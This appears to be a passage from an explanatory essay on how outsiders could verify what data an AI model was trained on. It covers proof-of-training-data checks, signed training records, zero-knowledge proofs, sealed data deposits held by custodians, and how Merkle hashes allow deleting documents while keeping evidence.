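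Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no practical way to verify that published weights (the numbers that make up a model) came from published data. Very few organisations could afford to train a large model again to compare the results, and even the same data and code would produce somewhat different weights, because large training runs are not exactly repeatable. Fully open models have the same problem. When OLMoTrace finds a phrase in Olmo's training data, the user still has to trust that Ai2 published the data it really used.

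In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a less compute-intensive check, which they called a proof of training data. The developer gives a trusted verifier the data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier tests whether the checkpoints are consistent with the data and code.

Part of the method stops a developer from training a model first and inventing a suitable dataset afterwards. The developer has to hash all the documents and use the hash to generate the model's random starting weights and the order of the documents in training. Changing even one comma later gives a completely different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

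The verifier can detect the real order because a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The verifier takes the model's average prediction error on texts it was never trained on and subtracts its error on the text in question. The difference should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the text and then fade. Testing 1% of the documents takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. If a stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat it, which takes additional computation.

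In experiments on a small model, GPT-2, these checks exposed invented checkpoints and cases where the developer had skipped some of the declared data. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because the verifier can't test a text without knowing about it. When the researchers added 5% outside computer code to one of the 18 stretches of training, the memory test showed nothing unusual, but the model's weights had moved further than normal, and repeating that stretch revealed the discrepancy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition in only a few places would escape detection, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data is generated during training.

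Liu and Sharma (2026) made a more practical version in *Training Witnesses* by recording evidence during training. After each update to the model, a program running beside the training software stores short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produce the recorded changes.

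The researchers tested this on models of up to about 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. The system detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, provided there was enough of it to affect the model's behaviour as poisoning attacks do.

Repeating 1% of training updates gives less assurance than a copyright owner would want, because a dishonest developer could easily hide a few articles, though they would struggle to hide a large pirate library. If one undeclared article affects a single update, the check has about a 1% chance of catching it. If undeclared material affects 500 updates, the chance is over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

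The practical version also depends on Liu and Sharma's strong assumption that the developer can't forge, copy or modify the recording program without being caught, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. This is probably good enough for a leaderboard of academic models, the use they propose. But a large company facing a lawsuit would have much more reason to attack the program, and more skilled staff to do it.

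Other methods avoid that assumption but have their own limits. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data used. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to its data and weights, proves that the weights came from training on that data, and can later answer auditors' questions without revealing either. This is almost exactly what auditors need when a corpus is secret, but proving a whole training run is extremely slow. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and large models have thousands of times as many parameters.

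*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) includes a newer kind of proof that doesn't require more computation as training gets longer. The proof certifies how well the finished model performs on inputs an auditor chooses, but it doesn't establish which documents the model learned from.

Developers could also train inside secure hardware that produces a signed report of what it ran. Users would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. According to Zingg and colleagues, the method has so far worked only for small models and fine-tuning.

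### Sealed deposits

Until such proofs become practical for large models, someone outside the company has to see the data. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer might disclose only hashes of the data and supply the data itself on an isolated computer system that both it and the verifier trust. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust that would confidentially check how a developer had trained its model, or hire outside verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

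A sealed deposit would combine these ideas. Before training, a developer would give an independent custodian a full copy of the data, with addresses and dates, and publish the Merkle root. Vetted auditors could later run searches on the custodian's machines and report the results without taking the data away. Court-ordered inspections already work somewhat like this, but they require a lawsuit, and by then the developer may have deleted the files.

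Storage would not be the main expense, since FineWeb's text would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token, and LAION-5B's pictures several hundred. Securing the data would be harder, because the custodian would hold several companies' trade secrets and many people's private documents, and would be an obvious target for hackers.

The developer could also leave something out of the deposit, which auditors could sometimes detect. If a model can reproduce a long article word for word and the article is not in the deposit, the deposit is probably incomplete. This test would miss articles that the model was trained on but did not memorise.

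### Keeping evidence and honouring deletion

The most serious objection to a deposit is that it keeps a copy of the data, even if that copy is sealed. An author who has won the destruction of a pirated copy of their book has not agreed to let a custodian keep one, and someone whose passport ended up in a web crawl may have a legal right to have it erased. A developer could also use the need for evidence as an excuse to keep data it should never have had.

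However, deleting training data can protect the developer more than the person who requested the deletion. If a developer deletes its copy of an author's book after training, the author loses the best proof that the developer used it, and the model still keeps whatever it learned. The dispute over OpenAI's deleted book datasets shows how hard it is to establish their contents from other files and witnesses.

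A Merkle tree allows a partial compromise, because it still works after the developer and the custodian have deleted a document. Suppose they delete document C but keep its hash, *c*. The root stays the same, and the proofs for A, B and D remain valid. Anyone with an exact copy of C and its nonce can still prove that C was in the set.

How to handle the nonce depends on the document. With a pirated book, the custodian could give the author the nonce and the exact file before deleting its own copy. The author could then prove that the book was in the training data, and the developer would no longer have a copy. The author would need the exact file because their own manuscript would have a different hash.

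If the record was a passport or a phone number, the custodian could destroy the nonce as well. The remaining hash would then be useless even to someone who had the original. If the nonce survived, or had never been used, anyone could recover a phone number from its hash by trying every possible number.

Somebody would have to keep a record of these deletions, or a developer could remove embarrassing files and claim to be protecting privacy. Ojewale and colleagues propose a tamper-evident log of who approved each important decision about a model and why, including exceptions for particular data sources. The same log could record each deletion, with its date and reason but without the deleted content.

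Auditors cannot search hashes for a leaked test question or use them to study what kinds of pages a developer chose. The custodian could therefore keep the full data for a fixed period, perhaps a few years, and then delete everything except the hashes and the log. Requests to erase personal data would have to take effect sooner. Some material, including child abuse images like those that led to LAION-5B's withdrawal, should never enter the deposit. Child-protection bodies could check a developer's files for known abuse images before the custodian received them.
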